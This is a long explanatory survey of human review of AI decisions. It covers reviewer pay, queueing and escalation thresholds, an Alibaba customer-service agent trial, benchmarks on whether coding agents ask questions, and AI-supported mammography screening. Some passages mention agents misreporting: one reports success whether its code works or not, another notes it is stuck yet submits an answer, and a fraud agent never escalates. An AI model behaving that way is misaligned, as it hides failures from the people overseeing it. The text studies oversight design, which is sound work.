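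Without AI, the doctor finds some tests worthwhile. The decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and the tests cost 0.244, which leaves 0.120. Suppose an AI now identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.300. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, so the doctor treats none of them and no longer finds testing worthwhile. The mildly ill patients whom the tests would have found go untreated, and the value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

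Whether this counts as harm depends on who bears the cost of the tests. Net of that cost, the doctor is better off with the AI (0.300 instead of 0.120). If the hospital values the doctor's time and the tests as the doctor does, it should be satisfied too. The loss matters when the reviewer skips effort that the organisation would have been willing to pay for.

Advice can also divert attention. In another example by Chen and colleagues, a reviewer sorts cases into three important categories and a routine one. The AI's advice sometimes makes the routine category likely enough that the reviewer starts considering it and puts less effort into telling the important categories apart. The quality of the decisions falls by only 0.6%. Under the same kind of information cost, this can't happen with three or fewer categories, or when all categories matter equally.

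These results qualify the earlier point that a good report lowers h. An agent may truthfully report that the login rewrite has no security hole and still lead the chief executive to approve it without asking whether it breaks a promise to a customer. Making reports more informative doesn't necessarily help. The researchers show that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. They recommend that organisations record what people check after receiving advice, as well as what they decide.

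### Paying people to look for rare errors

So far we have assumed that the reviewer wants to make good decisions. A paid reviewer may care more about getting through the cases, and the company can't see how carefully they read each one. Paying for correct decisions works badly when the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the more reliable AI becomes, the more it can cost to motivate people to oversee it.

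Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the arithmetic. The AI errs with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that share of the errors. In their simplest version the effort costs the reviewer e²/2, measured here in dollars. If the company pays R for each correct result, more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay only in the cases where the AI was wrong, so the reviewer chooses e = R × p. Getting an effort of 0.8 therefore requires

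R = 0.8 / p.

The payment is $8 per correct result if the AI errs in 10% of cases, $80 if it errs in 1% and $800 if it errs in 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 32 cents, and almost all the money goes to results that would have been correct without it.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, the pay needed to keep a reviewer careful rises without limit as errors become rarer, because a lazy reviewer's record becomes almost identical to a careful one's. More elaborate schemes may only slow this growth. The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A fine of $800 for each missed error would create the same incentive at a small average cost, but few reviewers would accept that risk.

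One proposal is for the company to plant errors. In a small random share of cases, it shows the reviewer a wrong answer from the AI and pays a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of the cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $16, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The bonuses average 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = $0.64 per case, however rare the AI's own errors become.

The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look more natural but are limited in number. In their calculations, the method achieved a given statistical precision for about 80% less money than standard methods on survey data and about 70% less on protein data. These calculations assume that reviewers behave as the formula predicts, so the savings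 are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

Their reviewers also have to supply the right answer. A reviewer who can only approve or reject could collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so a company that plants faulty changes among the requests would also need to penalise reviewers for rejecting changes it knows to be sound.

Selective escalation makes the paradox much milder. A well-calibrated agent with a 75% threshold escalates only cases where its proposal has at least a 25% chance of being wrong. At that error rate, a payment of $3.20 is enough to get an effort of 0.8. The paradox matters most where people have to approve every action of a reliable agent. It also returns when mistakes are so harmful that the threshold is 99%, because some escalated proposals then have only a 1% chance of being wrong.

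### What one more case costs everyone else

Until now, c_l has been mostly the price of the reviewer's labour. A reviewer who is busy with one case also keeps the others waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s.

Here s is the average length of a review and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy. The term c² measures how much reviews vary in length. It is 0 if all reviews take equally long and 1 if their lengths follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption under which many reviews are short and a few are very long. The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random moments.

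Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case on average, and c² is 1. If 3.2 cases arrive per hour, utilisation is 80% and the average wait is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the average review time, or one hour. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 3.8 per hour, utilisation is 95% and the average wait is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the average review time, or four hours and 45 minutes, which is almost five times as long.

Each additional escalation waits in the queue and delays the cases behind it. The third column of the table gives the average total waiting time that one more case adds, calculated from the same formula. The last column shows how this changes the threshold in the login example if each hour of waiting costs the company $1.

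| Utilisation | Average wait | Waiting added by one more case | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour | 6 hours | 73.5% |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 25 hours | 68.8% |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 100 hours | 50.1% |

At 80% utilisation, the delay adds $6 to the $100 that a review costs, and the threshold stays close to 75%. At 95% utilisation, the delay costs as much as the review, and an agent that kept using the 75% threshold would escalate many cases that it should keep. But a lower threshold would also shorten the queue and so reduce the delay, so the right threshold for a busy reviewer lies between 75% and the figure calculated from the delay at 95% utilisation.

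Reviewers respond to congestion as well. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk of an error and looks closely only if that risk exceeds

θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost of delaying other work, κ is how quickly checking removes errors and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts pass without a check. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer's cut-off rises from a risk of 10.6% to one of 32.9%. The reviewer checks less carefully just when there is more to find, and does so for a good reason.

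If the agent doesn't take the queue into account when it escalates cases, the reviewer will end up deciding which ones go without a review. The agent has already diagnosed each case, while the reviewer has only glanced at it, so the agent is usually better placed to make that decision, provided its estimates are reasonably good.

Errors that get through may also need repairs later, which take up the same people's time. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a task that takes people an hour with an AI-assisted version that usually takes 30 minutes but occasionally needs a long repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If people would be busy half the time without AI, using it lengthens the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, because one long repair delays every task behind it. If they would be busy 90% of the time, the shorter average task time matters more than the variation, and the average wait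 falls from about five hours to about three.

### Thresholds that follow the queue

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) developed a rule for deciding which social media posts people should review. In 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds. The software removes posts with a high average harmfulness score, keeps those with a low one and sends the rest to a person. Lykouris and Weng argue that the posts in the middle aren't always the ones that most need review. Suppose posts of one kind are equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good. Their average harm is zero, which puts them on the border between keeping and removing, but a wrong decision loses only 0.1 units. Posts of another kind do 10 units of harm with probability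 0.3 and 2 units of good otherwise. Their average harm is 1.6 units, so the software would remove them, at an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units. The expected loss for the first kind is 0.05 units, so a review of the second kind is worth 28 times as much.

Their rule multiplies this expected loss by how long the post will matter, and sends the post to a person if the result, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Fewer posts therefore qualify for review when the queue is long. When a reviewer becomes free, the rule picks a post from the largest group, after adjusting for how long such posts take to review. The researchers prove that the loss compared with an ideal system grows only with the square root of the time for which posts matter, whereas with AI alone or human review alone it can grow in proportion to that time.

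The rule has to learn how harmful each kind of post is from reviewers' labels, but reviewers label only the posts that the software sends them. If the software wrongly rates one kind as harmless, it sends no posts of that kind and gets no labels that would correct the error. Lykouris and Weng therefore have it occasionally send a post just to get the label, but never more than one such post at a time, so that learning takes up little of the reviewers' capacity.

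*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds that the AI may become less reliable, for example when fraudsters change their methods. In its model, the system should escalate a case if the expected loss from acting exceeds the combined cost of the review and the future delay that one more case will cause. The risk needed to justify an escalation therefore rises with the backlog. This threshold should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, unless the extra future queueing outweighs the extra danger.

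They also identify a limit that no threshold can overcome. Suppose 100 cases arrive per hour, and safety requires a human to decide 8 of them in normal times and 20 when the AI is unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. The average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4 reviews per hour. A team that can do 10 reviews per hour will keep up in normal times, but unless it gets more reviewers or fewer cases, over time its queue will grow without end or it will let unsafe cases through.

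In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a policy that responded to both the queue and the AI's reliability had a 55% lower cost than a fixed threshold. A policy that responded only to the queue achieved nearly all of that reduction. But the comparison is weak evidence. The paper gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, while its own figures imply 6. The fixed threshold also left reviewers with almost no queue while 41% of decisions were severe errors. That threshold evidently escalated far too few decisions, so a better one might have closed much of the gap.

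### Chatbots in front of human experts

Customer service has a similar structure, with a first line that solves what it can and passes on the rest. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a human agent at the first line who tries a list of solutions in order. After each failure, the agent can try the next solution, transfer the customer to an expert with an explanation (a warm transfer) or transfer the customer without one (a cold transfer). The best choice depends on how many attempts have failed, how many customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. When customers can wait in line, starting transfers once the waiting room is half full works almost as well as the best policy.

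According to a survey by Dada and colleagues, customers prefer warm transfers even if they have to wait longer. Chatbots usually make cold transfers, so the expert has to start again. An agent that hands over its findings in a form the reviewer can use is in effect making a warm transfer, which takes a language model little extra time. Numerical examples from Dada and colleagues also show that adding a chatbot can raise service quality. Because the chatbot takes over some requests, the company may find it profitable to keep its staff and let them spend longer on each remaining customer.

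A company that installs a chatbot doesn't know in advance how well it will handle each type of task. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, developed a method that learns this while the system is running. The method chooses how much to spend on the chatbot for each task, and spending more raises the chance of success. Failed tasks wait for a human in separate queues by type, and the method chooses which queue the human should serve next. It makes both choices by weighing the cost of the chatbot against the backlog, and it uses optimistic estimates for types it has seldom tried so that it keeps learning about them. The total loss from starting without this knowledge grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the average loss per task shrinks towards zero.

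The method relies on knowing when the chatbot has failed, because in the model by Montanari and colleagues every unsolved task goes to a person automatically. A coding agent that reports success whether or not its solution works would send the wrong tasks to the queue, and the method would learn the wrong success rates. The method suits work where failure is immediately obvious, such as helping a customer log in.

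### Does reviewing wear reviewers out?

Most of these models treat the reviewer's ability as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it requires, and that the way companies currently build agents makes this worse.

Over a working day, agents ask for one approval after another, and people stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring on an answer that people see before forming their own. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

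Over time, people who hand over a task get less practice at it, and beginners may never learn it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

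Their paper is an argument with no new data. The evidence it cites for lost skills comes mostly from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, and from developers' accounts of their experience. This evidence makes the long-term danger plausible but doesn't measure how fast a reviewer of escalated cases would lose the ability to judge them. The authors answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't prove that they won't adapt.

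Selective review addresses much of the first complaint. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer sees 135 changes instead of 1,000, and nearly a third of them contain a real fault, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend several designs of this type. An agent can have a list of actions that need no approval, software can check whatever doesn't require judgement, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting all of it for review.

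But selective review doesn't address the second complaint and may make it worse. A reviewer who sees only the hardest 135 changes gets no practice on ordinary ones and may lose the sense of what a sound change looks like. As the agent improves, it will escalate fewer and stranger cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that they sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Recording their judgement first should reduce anchoring, and it also gives the company a record of how often the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes.

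Like Yin and colleagues, they also propose planting known errors, but mainly to detect when a reviewer needs a break or more training. Another warning sign is reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This alone doesn't establish fatigue, because Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewers also check less when the queue is long, without being tired. A company could use its logs to distinguish the two causes, since fatigue should grow with the hours since the last break, and rational haste with the number of cases waiting. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use it for other purposes.

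Breaks, exercises and planted errors all take up reviewers' time, and losing even a little of it can make cases wait much longer. If the reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each case and is busy 80% of the time gives a tenth of the working day to practice, they will be busy for 89% of the remaining time, and the average wait will double from one hour to two. To keep the wait at one hour, the agent would have to escalate a tenth fewer cases.

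## Evidence from customer service and software agents

Most of the results on reviewers so far come from models and simulations. In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a trial in which its own customer service staff supervised an AI agent and took over the chats it couldn't finish. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

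### The experiment at Alibaba

The agent worked on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, and handled only standardised problems. It identified the problem, asked the customer for details and followed the company's written procedures. A worker supervised each chat and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand the chat to the worker, one when the customer asked for something the agent couldn't handle and the other when the customer seemed frustrated. The worker could follow the conversation on screen, so the gap between what the worker and the agent knew was smaller than it would be for a chief executive who can't read code.

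Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use the agent and 345 to continue without it. Nobody used it in the first two weeks of August. From 15 to 31 August, the first group supervised the agent on standardised problems and handled everything else themselves. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed. The data cover 680,676 chats, 5.8% of which were suitable for the agent. The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and the rating from 1 to 5 that customers left after 17% of chats.

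| | Duration | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | −3.2% | No clear change |
| Chats suitable for the agent | −16.8% | −0.41 |
| Other chats | −1.8% | +0.09 |

Workers were randomly assigned to get the agent, so these differences are good evidence of its effects. The share of customers who came back didn't clearly change in any of the three rows. In the chats suitable for the agent, however, the estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points, and a second analysis by the hour instead of by the day showed a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

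### Outcomes by type of escalation

To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats that the agent had started according to how they ended. In 65% of them, a worker had taken over from the agent. Using twelve characteristics, such as problem type, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message, they matched each chat with one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. The table gives the differences between the agent-started chats and their matches.

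| Type | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over before any alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No detectable change | −0.858 |

The researchers modelled the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which is only approximate. The exact conversion gives durations that are 21%, 50% and 10% longer for the three kinds of takeover, and 48% shorter for chats that nobody took over.

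After a technical escalation, workers needed extra time but got about the same results as if they had handled the whole chat, though the margin of error allows for a rating up to 0.18 points lower. Chats with an emotional escalation took the longest and had the worst results.

These comparisons use matched chats rather than random assignment. The type of escalation depends on what happened during the chat, and no one can tell from the tone of a first message which customers will later lose their temper. The emotional escalations include only customers who seemed frustrated, while the matched chats include many who stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a human a low rating too, so −0.928 probably overstates the harm the agent did.

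The matched ratings fit the randomised result, since the four changes, weighted by their shares, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 in the first table. About two-thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over. Wang and colleagues attribute these low ratings to how the agent communicated, because the customers were no more likely to come back. The monitoring program may also have missed many unhappy customers. In either case, an operator who examined only the escalated chats would miss most of the fall in ratings.

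### Why late takeovers went badly

Workers did less after an emotional escalation. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model classified workers as proactive in 44% of the transcripts from emotional escalations, compared with about 57% for the other two kinds of takeover. Workers also asked for less information and offered less specific solutions after emotional escalations, though they showed about as much empathy.

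Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they didn't expect to win back. There may also have been less left to do in chats that were nearly over. Pay may have mattered too, because workers seem to have lost no bonus by doing little in a failing chat. For chats suitable for the agent, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, whoever solved the problem, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. But pay can't explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations, because those chats were paid the same way.

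Emotional escalations came late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came earlier, and workers made about the same effort after both. The researchers conclude that the timing of a takeover matters more than who starts it. But they didn't vary the timing experimentally, and workers may have picked chats they could still save. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, chance could explain the difference in ratings between workers' own takeovers and emotional escalations, but probably not the difference in repeat contacts.

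If late takeovers fail more often, the escalation rule has to account for how waiting affects the worker's chances of success. Suppose a takeover counts as a loss of 1, a failed chat counts as a loss of 4, and a worker who takes over now fails 10% of the time. The expected loss from taking over now is then 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. If the worker's chances would be just as good one turn later, the agent can try again first without raising the expected loss, however unlikely it is to succeed. But if the worker would by then fail half of the time, the expected loss after an unsuccessful attempt is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. In that case, the agent should try again only if its chance of success is above 1 − 1.4/3, or about 53%. A monitoring program should therefore try to predict frustration instead of waiting for it to appear, even though this will cause some needless takeovers.

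### The gain on other chats

The workers who supervised the agent also got better ratings on the chats they handled alone, and random assignment supports this result. Workers typically had about three chats open at once, with or without the agent. With it, they switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six fewer seconds away from each one. The researchers attribute this to supervised chats needing less attention, which left more for the others. The quality bonus on those other chats may have encouraged workers to shift their attention to them.

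A gain of 0.09 points is small, but it applied to 94% of chats, so it offset the loss on the chats that went to the agent. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would fall if the agent took more than 18% of chats. The effects might change, since Alibaba built this agent in May 2024 and a current model would probably do better.

### An agent that never escalated

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) let the agent decide when to escalate, whereas at Alibaba workers and monitoring software decided. A conventional classifier first scored simulated mobile payments for signs of fraud. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B then investigated 60 payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and reasons, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

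The agent was right in 39 cases, while the classifier alone was right in 43. The agent overturned the classifier eight times and was right twice. Each time, it changed "fraud" to "not fraud" because the payment looked more like a legitimate example than a fraudulent one, and it wrote a coherent explanation. Eight cases are too few to prove that overturning the classifier was usually a mistake, since coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. But the agent never chose to escalate, even though it got 35% of the cases wrong.

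Sharma afterwards devised a rule that escalates a case when the agent disagrees with the classifier and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule would have escalated two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. The agent was right in 67.2% of the other 58, below the classifier's 71.7% on the full set. Because Sharma fitted the rule to these same cases, the result is weak evidence of how the rule would perform on new ones. Disagreement is also a limited warning sign, because the agent and the classifier were wrong together in 15 cases.

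### How often coding agents ask

Coding agents ask questions in everyday use. In 500,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to get credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. Stops for access or approval probably have more to do with authority than with knowledge.

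Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Yet they also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

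For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, and outsiders can inspect the logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers point out that the agent stopped much less often than in Anthropic's data. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. Asking a question first might have prevented some of this pushback, but not in cases where the agent understood the request and wrote faulty code.

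The two sources differ in their users, their dates and probably what they count as a question, so it is hard to say which is more typical. Baumann and colleagues studied only volunteers, and 16% of their sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. They also have no record of sessions where the user threw away all the agent's work. Anthropic's sample is much larger but covers a single developer's product, and Claude classified the sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

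People also seem to find it easiest to step in when an agent presents a finished plan. In the independent logs, presenting a plan made up 0.1% of the agents' recorded actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Users can often tell from a plan that the agent has misunderstood them, and stopping it then wastes little work because it hasn't changed any code.

Some developers measure blocked actions instead of questions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a separate classifier to check each action its agent is about to take. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way without involving the user. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats with this check are interrupted at least once. The figure doesn't include any dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

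### Whether agents notice missing information

Benchmarks can show how many questions an agent should have asked, which usage data can't, because researchers deliberately remove facts from a task and count how many of these gaps the agent asks about. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks with 1,131 gaps in total. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only if the question concerns one of the gaps.

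The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
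| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The decline in solved tasks exaggerates how often the models failed to ask, because a model has to resolve every gap to solve a task, and most tasks have three to five. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it asked about each gap independently at that rate, it would cover every gap in a four-gap task only 14% of the time. But the models did often fail to ask on the software tasks, where none asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

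The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Gemini's questions on the database tasks were broad, and only 36% concerned a real gap. Claude often identified a problem without acting on it. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An operator can't fix that by improving the agent's estimates of its own accuracy, because the agent had already identified the problem.

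Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Leaving aside the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score when the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. These results are encouraging, though the researchers tested each version on only 30 new tasks of each kind.

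In this benchmark, the human always has the missing fact. An agent that does well has learned to recognise what it doesn't know, but it might still fail to report a race condition that only it has found.

### Asking before the work begins

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 programming jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, decided when to stop, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of jobs, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%.

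The researchers used two cheaper models to measure how much asking helped. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs when it couldn't contact the client, 49% when it could ask questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking closed more than half of the gap between having no contact and having the full requirements, but the agents stopped asking too soon. When they started building, they had complete answers on only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Their instructions told them to clarify important details, so an agent without such instructions might ask even less.

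Li and colleagues also let the two cheaper models ask questions while writing code. Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left information out of the agent's instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. The Alibaba experiment didn't control this timing directly. On short tasks that required outside tools, agents missing part of the goal succeeded 40% of the time if they never received it. They succeeded 78% of the time if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 39% at seven-tenths. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point.

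The paper's results don't support the general claim in its summary that help after the midpoint is worse than none. On software repair tasks, agents that learned the goal nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Each figure comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude asked halfway through. That is probably too late for a question about the goal to prevent much wasted work.

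An agent can't solve this by asking all its questions before it looks at the case. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when Trinh and colleagues gave it only the written description of a database task, and 61% when it could explore the database. In the better of the two arrangements in *SWE-Clar*, the agent could inspect the client's files before and between its questions, but it couldn't start building until it had finished asking.

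## Evidence from medical screening and triage

Operators seldom learn what happened in the cases their agent didn't escalate. Medical screening is an exception because a missed cancer often causes symptoms later, so researchers can count it. Medical studies test different parts of escalation: which cases get a reviewer's attention, what information the reviewer receives, and how the reviewer responds to it.

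### Sweden's randomised trial

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few show cancer. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers, randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

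In the AI group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. An examination with a wrongly low score therefore missed the second reading, but one radiologist still read it. The software also marked suspicious areas to help radiologists detect cancers.

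| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but doesn't prove it was better. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

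The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. Combined with the rates in the table, these imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The fall in cancers between screenings alone would have raised sensitivity only to about 76%.

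Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the AI group, according to a January 2026 ecancer report on the trial's interim results. If standard screening takes two readings per examination, about one examination in eight in the AI group got a second reading. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% for further tests in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both.

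### Triage or the marks on the image

MASAI tested the choice of cases (triage) and the information given to radiologists (marks on the images) together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Compared with double reading, triage only removes readings, which can't directly reveal a tumour that two readers would have missed. It could help indirectly if radiologists are less tired because they have fewer images to read, or if they look harder at examinations they know are high-risk. Marks can directly draw attention to a tumour, so they are more likely to explain the extra cancers detected. Triage clearly accounts for the saved readings. A third group with triage but no marks would have separated the effects of the two on detection.

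Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the effect of case selection alone. Its radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. An AI can evidently help find more cancers by choosing which cases radiologists discuss, even if it doesn't influence their first reading. This selection differs from MASAI's because it adds cases to the discussion instead of removing second readers.

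### A label and an alert in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read every examination. The software, made by a company whose staff co-wrote the paper, labels examinations it rates as clearly unsuspicious "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist clears an examination that the software rates as highly suspicious, its "safety net" shows an alert that marks the region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists therefore form their own opinion before they see the alert, which should reduce anchoring.

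After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI support (6.7 cancers per 1,000 women) than without it (5.7). Recalls were no more common. The safety net seems to explain most of the gain. It showed alerts for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, recalled 541 of those women and found 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

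The "normal" label applied to 59% of examinations in the AI group. Radiologists still read these examinations, spending an average of 39 seconds on each reading, compared with 67 seconds for the other examinations. They recalled 1,905 of the women whose examinations were labelled normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. After accepting an alert, they found one cancer for every 2.7 recalls. At that speed, with two readings per woman, radiologists spent about 170 hours reading examinations labelled normal for each cancer they found.

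Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if the software had cleared the labelled examinations without a radiologist. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations. In Dai and Singh's model of patient pathways, the software would then have been a gatekeeper for the labelled cases, while the alert makes it a second opinion. The calculation omits cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which only later follow-up can reveal.

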